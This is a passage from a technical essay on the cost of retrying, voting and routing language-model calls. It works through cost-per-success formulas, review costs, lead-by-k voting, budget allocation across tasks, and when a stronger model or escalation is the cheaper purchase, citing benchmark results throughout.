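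The average number of tries needed to solve a task is sometimes infinite. In the earlier example of success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average keeps growing as the user allows more tries, from 2.9 with a cap of 10 to 5.2 with a cap of 100 and 7.5 with a cap of 1,000. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that the average is also infinite whenever the exponent $\alpha$ in the power law for unsolved tasks, $k^{-\alpha}$, is below 1. They measured an $\alpha$ of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. A real set of tasks is finite, so its average would be finite too unless the model can't solve some of the tasks at all, but a few tasks could take up most of the tries.

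### The price of the wording effect

Uneven wordings raise costs in the same way as uneven tasks. Take the question with five equally common wordings, which succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose that the user has a perfect checker. If the program keeps retrying whichever wording the user happened to type, the average number of tries is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.8}+\frac{1}{0.3}+\frac{1}{0.1}\right)\approx 3.4$$

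If one of the five wordings is picked at random for each try, every try has a 0.6 probability of success, and the average number of tries is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Going through the wordings in random order without repeats lowers the average slightly further, to about 1.6.

The wording effect therefore doubles the cost of querying here, and nearly all of the extra cost comes from users who typed the last two wordings. Someone who typed one of the best wordings would have needed only 1.1 tries on average, and switching would increase that number. A sensible compromise is to try the user's own wording first and switch to a paraphrase only after a failure, since a failure suggests the wording may be bad. Writing and checking the paraphrases adds to the cost, but a company can spread that cost over many requests by rewording a template instead of each question.

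### Adding the cost of human review

*HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) calculates the cost of retries, including human review. The benchmark covers image editing, but the same accounting applies to text. It has 100 marketing and design tasks, such as adding a handle to a mug without changing anything else. Each of seven models made ten attempts at every task, and five people voted on whether each image passed.

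Chan and Allen assume that a reviewer paid $50 an hour spends 20 seconds on each image, which comes to about 28 cents. They also assume that users give up after four tries. For each task, they work out the average number of tries and the chance of success under that cap, then average both over tasks. The cost per success is

$$\frac{\text{average tries}\times(c+v)}{\text{share of tasks solved within four tries}}$$

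The last column below shows the cost of one try, including review, divided by the model's average pass rate.

| Model | Price per image | Images that passed | Tasks solved within four tries | Cost per success | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverflow 2 (beta) | $0.15 | 82.7% | 90.5% | $0.66 | $0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $0.134 | 63.8% | 79.9% | $0.95 | $0.65 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | $0.17 | 61.2% | 70.3% | $1.30 | $0.73 |
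| Qwen Image Edit 2511 | $0.03 | 45.4% | 57.4% | $1.33 | $0.68 |
| Seedream 4.5 | $0.04 | 34.4% | 59.9% | $1.39 | $0.92 |
| Flux 2 Max | $0.10 | 45.7% | 63.8% | $1.41 | $0.83 |
| Seedream 4.0 | $0.03 | 35.6% | 57.4% | $1.42 | $0.86 |

The simple estimate is too low for every model, and for Qwen it is only about half the true figure. If all tasks had been equally hard for Qwen, four tries would have solved 91% of them. They solved only 57% because Qwen almost always failed on some tasks. The user still paid for four images and four reviews on each task it failed to solve.

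Review makes up about 90% of the cost of each try for the models priced at 3 cents and 62% for GPT Image 1.5, so the ranking depends on the assumed review time of 20 seconds. If review were free, Qwen would be the cheapest of the seven at 13 cents per success. Chan and Allen work for Sourceful, which makes Riverflow, and they wrote the tasks there. The five raters didn't know which model had made each image, which guards against bias in the grading but not in the choice of tasks.

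### Delays, unlucky runs and actions that can't be repeated

The number of tries varies a lot. When $p$ is 0.3, the average is 3.3 tries and the standard deviation, $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, is 2.8. If each try takes 20 seconds, the user waits 67 seconds on average, but 4% of tasks need more than nine tries and take over three minutes.

Parallel calls shorten the wait but cost more. Nine simultaneous calls would include a right answer 96% of the time after about 20 seconds, but would use nine calls instead of an average of 3.3. Running three at a time until one passes takes an average of about 30 seconds and 4.6 calls. In practice, parallel calls take somewhat longer because the user may have to wait for the slowest one.

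A buyer with many tasks cares more about the total bill. Solving 1,000 tasks at a 30% success rate per try takes about 3,333 tries on average, with a standard deviation of 88, so the bill is predictable to within a few percent. It becomes much less predictable when some tasks are far harder than others. Under the formula of Meir and colleagues, with $\alpha$ at 0.34, the number of tasks that a fixed budget solves has a standard deviation of about 87% of its average, however large the budget. Their formula assumes an endless supply of tasks and a user who never gives up on one. A cap makes the bill predictable again, since no task can then take more than $K$ tries.

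When a task has several steps, the maximum number of tries can be far above the average. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give the example of a 100-step task with up to 12 tries per step. The user has to reserve 1,200 tries, but if the checker rejects half of all attempts, the average is under 200. This assumes that the program checks each step and keeps the ones that pass. If it checked only at the end, even a ten-step task would need an average of 1,024 complete runs at the same odds per step. Raising the cap on tries wouldn't make the accepted steps more reliable. In their example, a one-in-5,000 chance of wrongly accepting each step already causes about 2% of tasks to fail.

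The formulas so far assume that a failed try costs only the call and the check, but it can cost much more when an agent issues refunds. If the agent handles a case correctly 80% of the time and the program retries until it succeeds, the agent makes an average of one mistake for every four successes. If a mistaken refund costs $40, these mistakes add an average of $10 to the cost of each success, while the calls may cost only a few cents. The agent should therefore only propose a refund on each try, and the program should issue one refund at the end.

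Even a correct refund is unsafe to repeat. If the connection drops after the agent sends the request, the program gets no confirmation of whether the payment went through, and retrying may pay the customer twice. Many payment systems accept a unique reference number with each request and ignore duplicates. With systems that don't, the program has to check the account before retrying. An email has no such protection once sent, so single-call accuracy matters most for actions like this.

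### Voting until one answer leads

Voting needs no checker, so its cost is the number of votes times the price of a call. Using a fixed number of votes wastes money on easy questions. One alternative is to keep sampling until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each vote is right with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$. If it contains $n$ wrong votes, it has $n+k$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{n+k}(1-p)^n$. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^n(1-p)^{n+k}$. The first is always $\left(p/(1-p)\right)^k$ times as likely as the second, so these are the odds that the vote ends correctly. The accuracy is

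$$A=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Each vote changes the right answer's lead by $2p-1$ on average, and the final lead averages $k(2A-1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the average number of votes, $k(2A-1)/(2p-1)$. The table shows how many votes it takes to reach at least 99% accuracy.

| Single-call accuracy | Lead needed | Average votes | Votes needed if the number is fixed in advance |
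|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 59 | about 133 |
| 70% | 6 | 15 | 31 |
| 80% | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A model that answers correctly 60% of the time needs about nine times as many votes as one that does so 80% of the time. As accuracy approaches 50%, the number of votes keeps rising while the benefit disappears. At exactly 50%, reaching a lead of 12 takes 144 votes on average, and the result is equally likely to be right or wrong. Below 50%, the rule settles on the wrong answer.

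The calculation assumes that every vote has the same chance of being right, which is nearly true for repeated runs of one prompt but not across a set of different questions. If a model scores 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, its average accuracy is 60%. Voting until one answer leads by 12 then gives the right answer on almost all of the first half and almost none of the second, so accuracy is about 50% instead of the predicted 99%. Voting also stops after an average of 22 or 23 votes instead of the predicted 59, which makes the results look more decisive than expected even though half of them are wrong.

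*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the current position and the overall strategy, and returned the next move. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single call per move would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. By the formula, requiring a lead of two on every move would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would succeed 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

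Most moves needed only the minimum of three votes, so the program averaged a little over three calls per move. It ran the first three calls in parallel, which wasted none because the rule can't stop before three votes. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

The votes weren't fully independent. If every move had been equally hard, at most one or two should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Many more did when the program accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and one move took 18 rounds of sampling. Discarding badly formatted answers and those over 750 tokens reduced these double errors. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, so the most expensive calls were also among the least reliable. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the prompt supplied the strategy and a program could compare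 moves exactly.

### Stopping a vote early

A user who prefers a fixed number of votes can still save calls by stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. In a five-vote sample with two possible answers, that happens when one answer has three votes. If a single call is right 80% of the time, this takes 3.6 calls on average instead of 5 and always returns the same answer as the full vote, which is right 94% of the time. Stopping when one answer leads by two votes is also right 94% of the time and takes only 2.9 calls on average.

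Larger savings require stopping before the result is certain. Bahuguna's rule, for example, stopped when at least six of the first eight votes agreed. Such rules save the most when a model nearly always gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. They also make the user wait, because the program has to collect some votes before deciding whether to request more.

### Many tasks on one budget

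If a budget won't cover every task, the order of the tries matters. Take 100 tasks, half with a 90% success rate and half with 10%, and a budget of 100 tries. Trying each task once will solve 50, while retrying each task until it passes before starting the next will solve about 19, because the hard tasks use up most of the tries.

Meir and colleagues call this second approach Reset-and-Discard. The program tries every task once, removes those that pass and repeats this with the rest until the budget runs out. They prove that no other way of dividing up independent tries solves more tasks on average for the same budget, provided the program can't tell in advance which tasks are hard. Each failed try makes it more likely that a task is hard, so the next try is more likely to succeed on a task with fewer failures.

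To test the method, they recorded up to 100 tries at each problem and replayed them in both orders. The table shows the share of problems solved with a budget equal to one try per problem and with three times that budget.

| Benchmark and model | One try per problem: each to completion | One try per problem: Reset-and-Discard | Three tries per problem: each to completion | Three tries per problem: Reset-and-Discard |
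|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 81.3% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 93.2% | 74.4% | 97.3% |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 63.7% | 24.5% | 84.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 46.5% | 30.3% | 76.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 71.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% |

The gaps are this large mainly because the comparison method almost never stops retrying a problem it hasn't solved. On GSM8K, it did worse with the 70B model than with the less accurate 8B model. The 70B model apparently failed all 100 recorded tries on about 2.5% of the problems, and those failures alone would use an average of 2.5 tries per problem across the whole set. A cap of two tries per problem would avoid most of this waste. With that cap, the smaller budget would have reached about 94% of the problems and solved at least 87% of the whole set.

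Meir and colleagues tested several tries in a row, but probably not fairly. On HumanEval, the 70B model solved 85% of the problems on the first try. Only the other 15% need a second, so allowing two tries should use about 1.15 per problem. Yet the reported figure exactly doubles, from 44.4% with one try per problem to 88.8% with two, as if solved problems had also used their second try.

Reset-and-Discard's advantage shrinks when the checker is poor. When the checker accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones, Reset-and-Discard solved 77.3% of GSM8K with the 8B model and the smaller budget, compared with 67.5% for the other order. False acceptances helped the other order by moving it past the hard problems, but they left wrong answers in the results. Reset-and-Discard also saves no tries if the user must eventually solve every task, because each task needs the same number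 of tries in any order. It suits overnight batches better than live customers, who would have to wait for a whole round before the program returned to their request.

*A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a second attempt at the same item brings only 4% to 9% of the first attempt's benefit, measured as the fall in the logarithm of the failure rate. If one attempt fails on 10% of items, two attempts would still fail on 8% to 9% of them, compared with 1% if every item were equally hard.

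That figure is a poor basis for budgeting language model retries. Ignatov describes the data as coming from 21 classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), so the "attempts" appear to be different programs judging the same item, not repeated runs of one model. By the same measure, GPT-5's second try on FrontierMath brought roughly a quarter of the first try's benefit, raising its success rate from 29% to 35%. A buyer can measure the benefit of a retry by running a sample of tasks twice and counting how many first-run failures succeed on the second run.

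## When a more reliable model is the better purchase

Suppose a buyer can check every answer perfectly and has to choose between two models. The weaker model costs $c_w$ per call and is right with probability $p_w$, the stronger one costs $c_s$ and is right with probability $p_s$, and checking an answer costs $v$ in both cases. The average cost per success is the cost of one try divided by its chance of success, so retrying the weaker model is cheaper as long as

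$$\frac{c_w+v}{p_w}<\frac{c_s+v}{p_s}$$

Solving for $v$ gives the checking cost at which the two options cost the same:

$$v^*=\frac{c_s\,p_w-c_w\,p_s}{p_s-p_w}$$

For example, if the weaker model costs 1 cent per answer and is right 30% of the time, and the stronger one costs 10 cents and is right 90% of the time, they break even when reviewing each answer costs (0.10 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 0.9)/0.6 = $0.035. A reviewer paid $50 an hour earns that in about 2.5 seconds.

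| Reviewer's time per answer | Cost per success, weaker model | Cost per success, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| None (automatic check) | 3 cents | 11 cents |
| 2.5 seconds | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| 20 seconds | 96 cents | 42 cents |
| 2 minutes | $5.59 | $1.96 |

If checking is free, the weaker model is cheaper whenever the price ratio (10 here) is larger than the accuracy ratio (3). As checking gets more expensive, the price of a call matters less, and the weaker model ends up costing nearly three times as much as the stronger one.

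The cost of cleaning up after a failed try, such as undoing a wrong booking, has the same break-even of 3.5 cents. Either model eventually succeeds once, but the weaker one fails an average of 2.3 times first and the stronger one 0.1 times. If the task allows only one try, the stronger model costs 9 cents more and is 60 percentage points more accurate, so it is the better purchase if a right answer is worth more than 15 cents.

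These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the weaker model's 30% success rate is an average of 58% on half the tasks and 2% on the other half. If checking is free, retrying it until it succeeds costs an average of 26 cents per task, not 3, and the stronger model is cheaper at 11 cents.

### Too expensive or out of reach

Resampling a weak model may reach the accuracy a buyer wants but cost more than using a stronger model. It may also never reach that accuracy, because the model can't solve some tasks, the checker accepts wrong answers, or the most common answer in a vote is wrong. A pilot on 50 to 100 typical tasks can test for both problems.

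To compare costs, the buyer runs both models on the pilot tasks with the same retry limit that the finished system will have. The cost per success is the total bill, including checks, divided by the number of tasks solved. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares software set-ups for agents, uses a similar figure that includes money spent on crashed runs, so it is a more conservative estimate.

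To find out whether the target is within reach, the buyer runs the weaker model about 20 times on each pilot task and has someone grade the answers. What to count depends on how the finished system will choose an answer:

- With a checker, count the tasks with at least one right answer, and the share of accepted answers that are right.
- With a vote, count the tasks on which the most common answer is right.

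If one of these shares is below the target and barely rises between 10 and 20 runs, more runs are unlikely to help.

A task with no successes may still be solvable. After $n$ failures and no successes, the success rate is probably below about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so a success costs at least $(c_w+v)\,n/3$ on average. In the example with free checking, this minimum reaches 11 cents, the cost of a success from the stronger model, after 33 failures. The buyer can switch then without knowing whether the task was impossible.

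Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, found that resampling a large model 30 times did not match a single answer from a smaller reasoning model. Llama 3.3 70B answered each MATH-500 problem 30 times and was right at least once on 91.0% of them. Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which has about an eighth as many parameters, averaged 96.1% with one answer per problem. To match it, Llama would have to solve 26 of the 45 problems it had failed in all 30 attempts, and the user would need a perfect checker to pick out the correct answers. However, Nemotron's median answer was four times as long as Llama's.

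A pilot also needs a limit on answer length. In Chen's test, 31 of 45,000 answers reached the maximum of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended by repeating the same text in a loop. An answer of that length has as many tokens as about 140 typical answers from the Llama model.

### When repeated cheap calls won

In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared prices on the 300 software issues of SWE-bench Lite, using the same agent software for every model.

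| Model | Tries per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek solved the most issues for less than a third of the price of either rival, but the benchmark's tests identified the working patches for free. If a person had to review all five DeepSeek patches, DeepSeek would lose its cost advantage over Claude once each review cost about 4 cents, which buys 3 seconds of a $50-an-hour reviewer's time.

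The better choice also depended on the task. With equal computation, Llama 3 8B solved more problems than the 70B version on three mathematics benchmarks, but the 70B version almost always solved more in competitive programming.

A cheap model can also be the better purchase when answers are chosen by voting. Before running the million-move puzzle described earlier, Meyerson and colleagues estimated several models' error rates on a sample of moves and projected the cost of the full run. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 nano had the cheapest tokens and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still, but the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini because its provider's service was more dependable.

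The lead-by-$k$ rule explains why fewer errors were worth so little here. For a 95% chance of finishing the puzzle, a lead of three votes is enough if the model errs on fewer than about one move in 270. A lead of two requires fewer than one error in 4,500 moves, and a single call per move requires fewer than one in 20 million. A model that errs once in 1,000 moves therefore needs about three calls per move, while one that errs once in 5,000 needs about two, so the more reliable model is worth at most 50% more per call.

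Meyerson and colleagues also suggest choosing the model with the lowest $c/p$, but this shortcut can mislead when accuracies differ widely. A model that is right on 90% of moves would need a lead of eight, which takes about ten calls per move. To be the cheaper choice, it would have to cost less than 30% as much per call as a model that is right on 99.9% of moves. By $c/p$ alone, a per-call cost 90% as high would be low enough. Their cost projections avoid this problem because they include the required lead.

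On a user's own hardware, extra tries can be cheaper than the number of calls suggests. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, point out that a chip generating one answer spends most of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. Several answers generated together can share each reading, so they take little extra time until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In a simplified calculation, a small model with $P_s$ parameters is no slower than a single try from a larger one with $P_r$ parameters as long as it makes at most

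$$K_{\text{sys}}=\frac{P_r}{P_s}\times\frac{B}{N}$$

tries, where $N$ is the number of prompts the chip handles at once and $B$ is the number of answers at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. $B$ is about 295 on an Nvidia H100. For models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the limit is over 1,300 tries with one user but only about 7 with 200 users. Real limits are lower because the calculation leaves out several sources of delay.

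The researchers then compared eight parallel attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with one by the 32B version on an Nvidia B200 chip. The 7B model used tests available at the time to pick an answer, and separate tests determined whether that answer was right.

| Benchmark | 7B, eight tries | 32B, one try | Speed of 7B relative to 32B | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× | 1.9× |
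| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

The 32B model could have used the same tests to retry, so the table compares the cost of reaching similar accuracy, not the best each model can do. When a compressed 7B model had to write its own tests, it scored 1.1 to 3.9 points below the 32B model after eight tries.

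Retrying worked best when the smaller model could solve nearly the same tasks as the larger one, but less often. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model trailed by 8.7 points with one try, but by only 1.4 points in the share of tasks solved within 50 tries. On LiveCodeBench, it still trailed by 5.7 points after 50 tries. In a longer test, 500 tries produced no correct program for 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks, so even a perfect checker could not have found one.

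The break-even point also depends on the device. On Apple's M3 Max, four tries with a version of Qwen3.6 27B compressed to one bit per parameter took longer than one try with the uncompressed model, but on the M5 Pro the four tries were about 1.6 times as fast as the one.

### Cost per right answer across models

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) compared models by dividing the cost of one attempt by the model's success rate. A model that never solves a problem would have an infinite cost, so they assumed that a human expert takes over whenever that is cheaper. The table gives the average cost per problem.

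| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.22 | $25.38 | $2.06 | $14.67 |
| GPT-4o | $0.17 | $14.07 | $0.96 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.22 | $8.07 | $0.90 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.11 | $8.18 | $0.76 | $2.03 |

On the hardest problems, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini cost far less than the GPT-4o models, even though o1's price per token was much higher. Experts' fees probably make up most of the higher totals, so the reasoning models saved money mainly by leaving fewer problems for experts to solve. On two-digit additions, which every model handled well, o1 cost about 350 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

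Erol and colleagues also found that voting over three or four answers brought no savings on any of six benchmarks. This follows from their measure, which is cost per success. A vote over $k$ answers costs $k$ times as much as a single answer. It can be right only if at least one of those answers is right, and the chance of that is at most $kp$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right. Voting therefore can't lower the cost per success. The measure suits buyers who can recognise a right answer at no cost, but people usually use voting because they can't do that.

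An average cost per success can also make a cheap model look better than it is for valuable tasks. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran agents three times on each task and divided the cost of all three runs by the share of tasks they solved every time. By this measure GLM 5 Turbo cost $0.58 per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $2.06. But Sonnet solved 68.3% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 57.1% for GLM. If each request runs only once, as in everyday use, Sonnet would cost 36 cents more per request, or about $3.20 for each additional task it handles reliably. A company that loses $20 whenever a request goes wrong, and can't check and retry, should probably pay for Sonnet.

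The required reliability can also change how models rank on cost. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ranks 18 models on business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about 13 cents, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When the researchers instead divided each model's cost by the number of tasks it solved in all 20 runs, GPT-6 Astra rose to second and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third.

The strongest model can also be the most expensive per solved task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate but cost $838 per solved task, against $19 for Hunyuan hy4. Its runs cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't. A spending limit per task could therefore save more than a change of model. For example, if every solved task cost less than $300, a $300 limit would roughly halve GPT-6 Astra's cost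 per solved task.

For agents, a larger token budget may not bring an older model up to a newer one's performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 30 million tokens per attempt on software, mathematics and medical tasks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. Splitting the budget between parallel attempts helped most on plain questions and least on tasks in which the model changes files or other parts of its environment.

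### What falling prices change

Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. The rate varies by task. Erol and colleagues found that between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a right answer halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 but only every 7.1 months on AIME. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that token prices for a given level of performance may fall 10- to 1,000-fold a year.

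If both models' prices fall by the same factor, the better choice stays the same when checking is free, because the price ratio doesn't change. But the break-even checking cost $v^*$ falls with the prices. In the example, a 13-fold fall takes it from 3.5 cents to 0.27 cents, the cost of a fifth of a second of the reviewer's time. Cheaper calls therefore favour the stronger model when people do the checking, because their wages don't fall with token prices.

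The relevant price is the cost of a whole task, including every token the model writes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but matches Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of tests at about 40% of the cost per task.

Models in the same family can differ widely in price. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports index scores of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55 for Terra at about half Sol's cost per task, and 51 for Luna at about a fifth of Sol's cost. If these scores were success rates on equally hard tasks, Luna with retries would be cheaper than Sol unless checking each answer cost more than about five times as much as a Sol run. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for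 every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or Luna was either better at no extra cost or as good for less.

### Sending only some tasks to the stronger model

A buyer can also start with the cheap model and pass on the tasks it fails. With a perfect checker, another cheap try is worth making as long as its chance of success is above

$$\frac{c_w+v}{(c_s+v)/p_s}$$

because a success saves the whole cost of solving the task with the stronger model. In the example with free checking, this threshold is 9%. If the weaker model succeeds 58% of the time on half the tasks and 2% on the rest, its chance of success is 30% on the first try, 19% on the second, 11% on the third and 6% on the fourth. The buyer should therefore make three cheap tries and then switch, which costs an average of 7.9 cents per task, compared with 11 cents for the stronger model alone. If each check takes 20 seconds of a reviewer's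 time, the threshold rises to 69% and the buyer should start with the stronger model.

A simple rule for switching models can be enough. On short Python exercises, *Resample or Reroute?* (2026) found that always switching to another model did better than always resampling the first. Two programs that decided case by case whether to resample or switch did no better than always switching.

Without a checker, the usual method is to sample the cheap model several times and pass on the questions on which its answers disagree. If the system draws $k$ cheap samples per question and passes on a share $e$ of the questions, it costs less than using the stronger model for everything only when

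$$\frac{c_s}{c_w}>\frac{k}{1-e}$$

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) tested switching models on 500 questions from HotpotQA. Phi-4, a small model, answered each question five times, and GPT-OSS took over when too few of the answers agreed. GPT-OSS handled 45% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 55.2%. Sending it a random 45% of the questions raised accuracy to 52.4%, half the gain.

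However, if sending a random 45% of the questions to GPT-OSS adds 2.8 points, sending all of them should add about 6 and bring accuracy to roughly 56%. The system would then have matched GPT-OSS alone at best, and would have saved money only if a GPT-OSS call cost more than nine times as much as a Phi-4 call. A looser rule, which sent 30% of the questions to GPT-OSS and scored 54.4%, was better value, because the stricter rule sent 78 more questions to get four more right.

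Disagreement between samples can't reveal errors a model repeats every time. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 got two of 77 questions wrong and gave the same wrong answers in all five samples. If GPT-5 were the cheaper model and questions went to a more reliable one only when its samples disagreed, neither question would have been passed on. Reasoning may make such repeated errors more common, since Althoubi found that on open-ended questions it cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of what it was without reasoning.

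Agreement also works less well when answers are hard to group. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) found that agreement among eight samples was a useful guide on MATH-500 but a poor one for database queries and code.

Checking one model against another catches some repeated errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests a method that accepts an answer if two different models agree and otherwise asks a panel of four. The method solved 70% of the AIME 2024 problems (21 of 30), compared with 37% (11 of 30) for a vote among answers from one model, using the same average number of calls. The test has only 30 problems, but the difference is large. On GPQA the scores were 37% and 29%.

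Some questions are too hard for both models, and sending them to the more reliable one wastes a call. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests declining to answer these. An escalation rule tuned for one pair of models may not suit another, so a buyer who changes models should repeat the pilot.

### Training a model to depend less on wording

If wording causes most of the errors, a developer can train the model to handle different phrasings. The obvious method is to include several phrasings of each instruction in the training data. Frederic Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that these phrasings partly conflict. Each one produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every parameter. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their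 total size.

Sadrieh developed two methods to reduce this cancellation. Prompt-TIES discards very small adjustments, finds the direction that most of the rest share, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. For example, if four phrasings produce adjustments of +4, +3, −2 and +0.1, a plain average is about 1.3, while Prompt-TIES discards the last two and gets 3.5. Prompt-DARE discards adjustments at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

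When training updated all of a model's parameters, both methods nearly halved the variance across wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Halving the variance lowers the standard deviation by about 30%, so wording still has a substantial effect. The other training methods in the comparison raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variance. All of the models were small, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

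Training costs money once and can then save money on every request. In the earlier example of five wordings, retrying whichever one the user typed took 3.4 tries on average. If training gave every wording the average success rate of 60%, the average would fall to 1.7 tries. At 1 cent per try, $5,000 of training would pay for itself after about 300,000 requests. Drawing a random wording for each try gives the same average without training, if the buyer has a checker and some good paraphrases. Training makes more sense for a developer who has neither, or whose agent gets only one try. It requires access to the model's parameters, which rules out most models that companies offer only as an online service.
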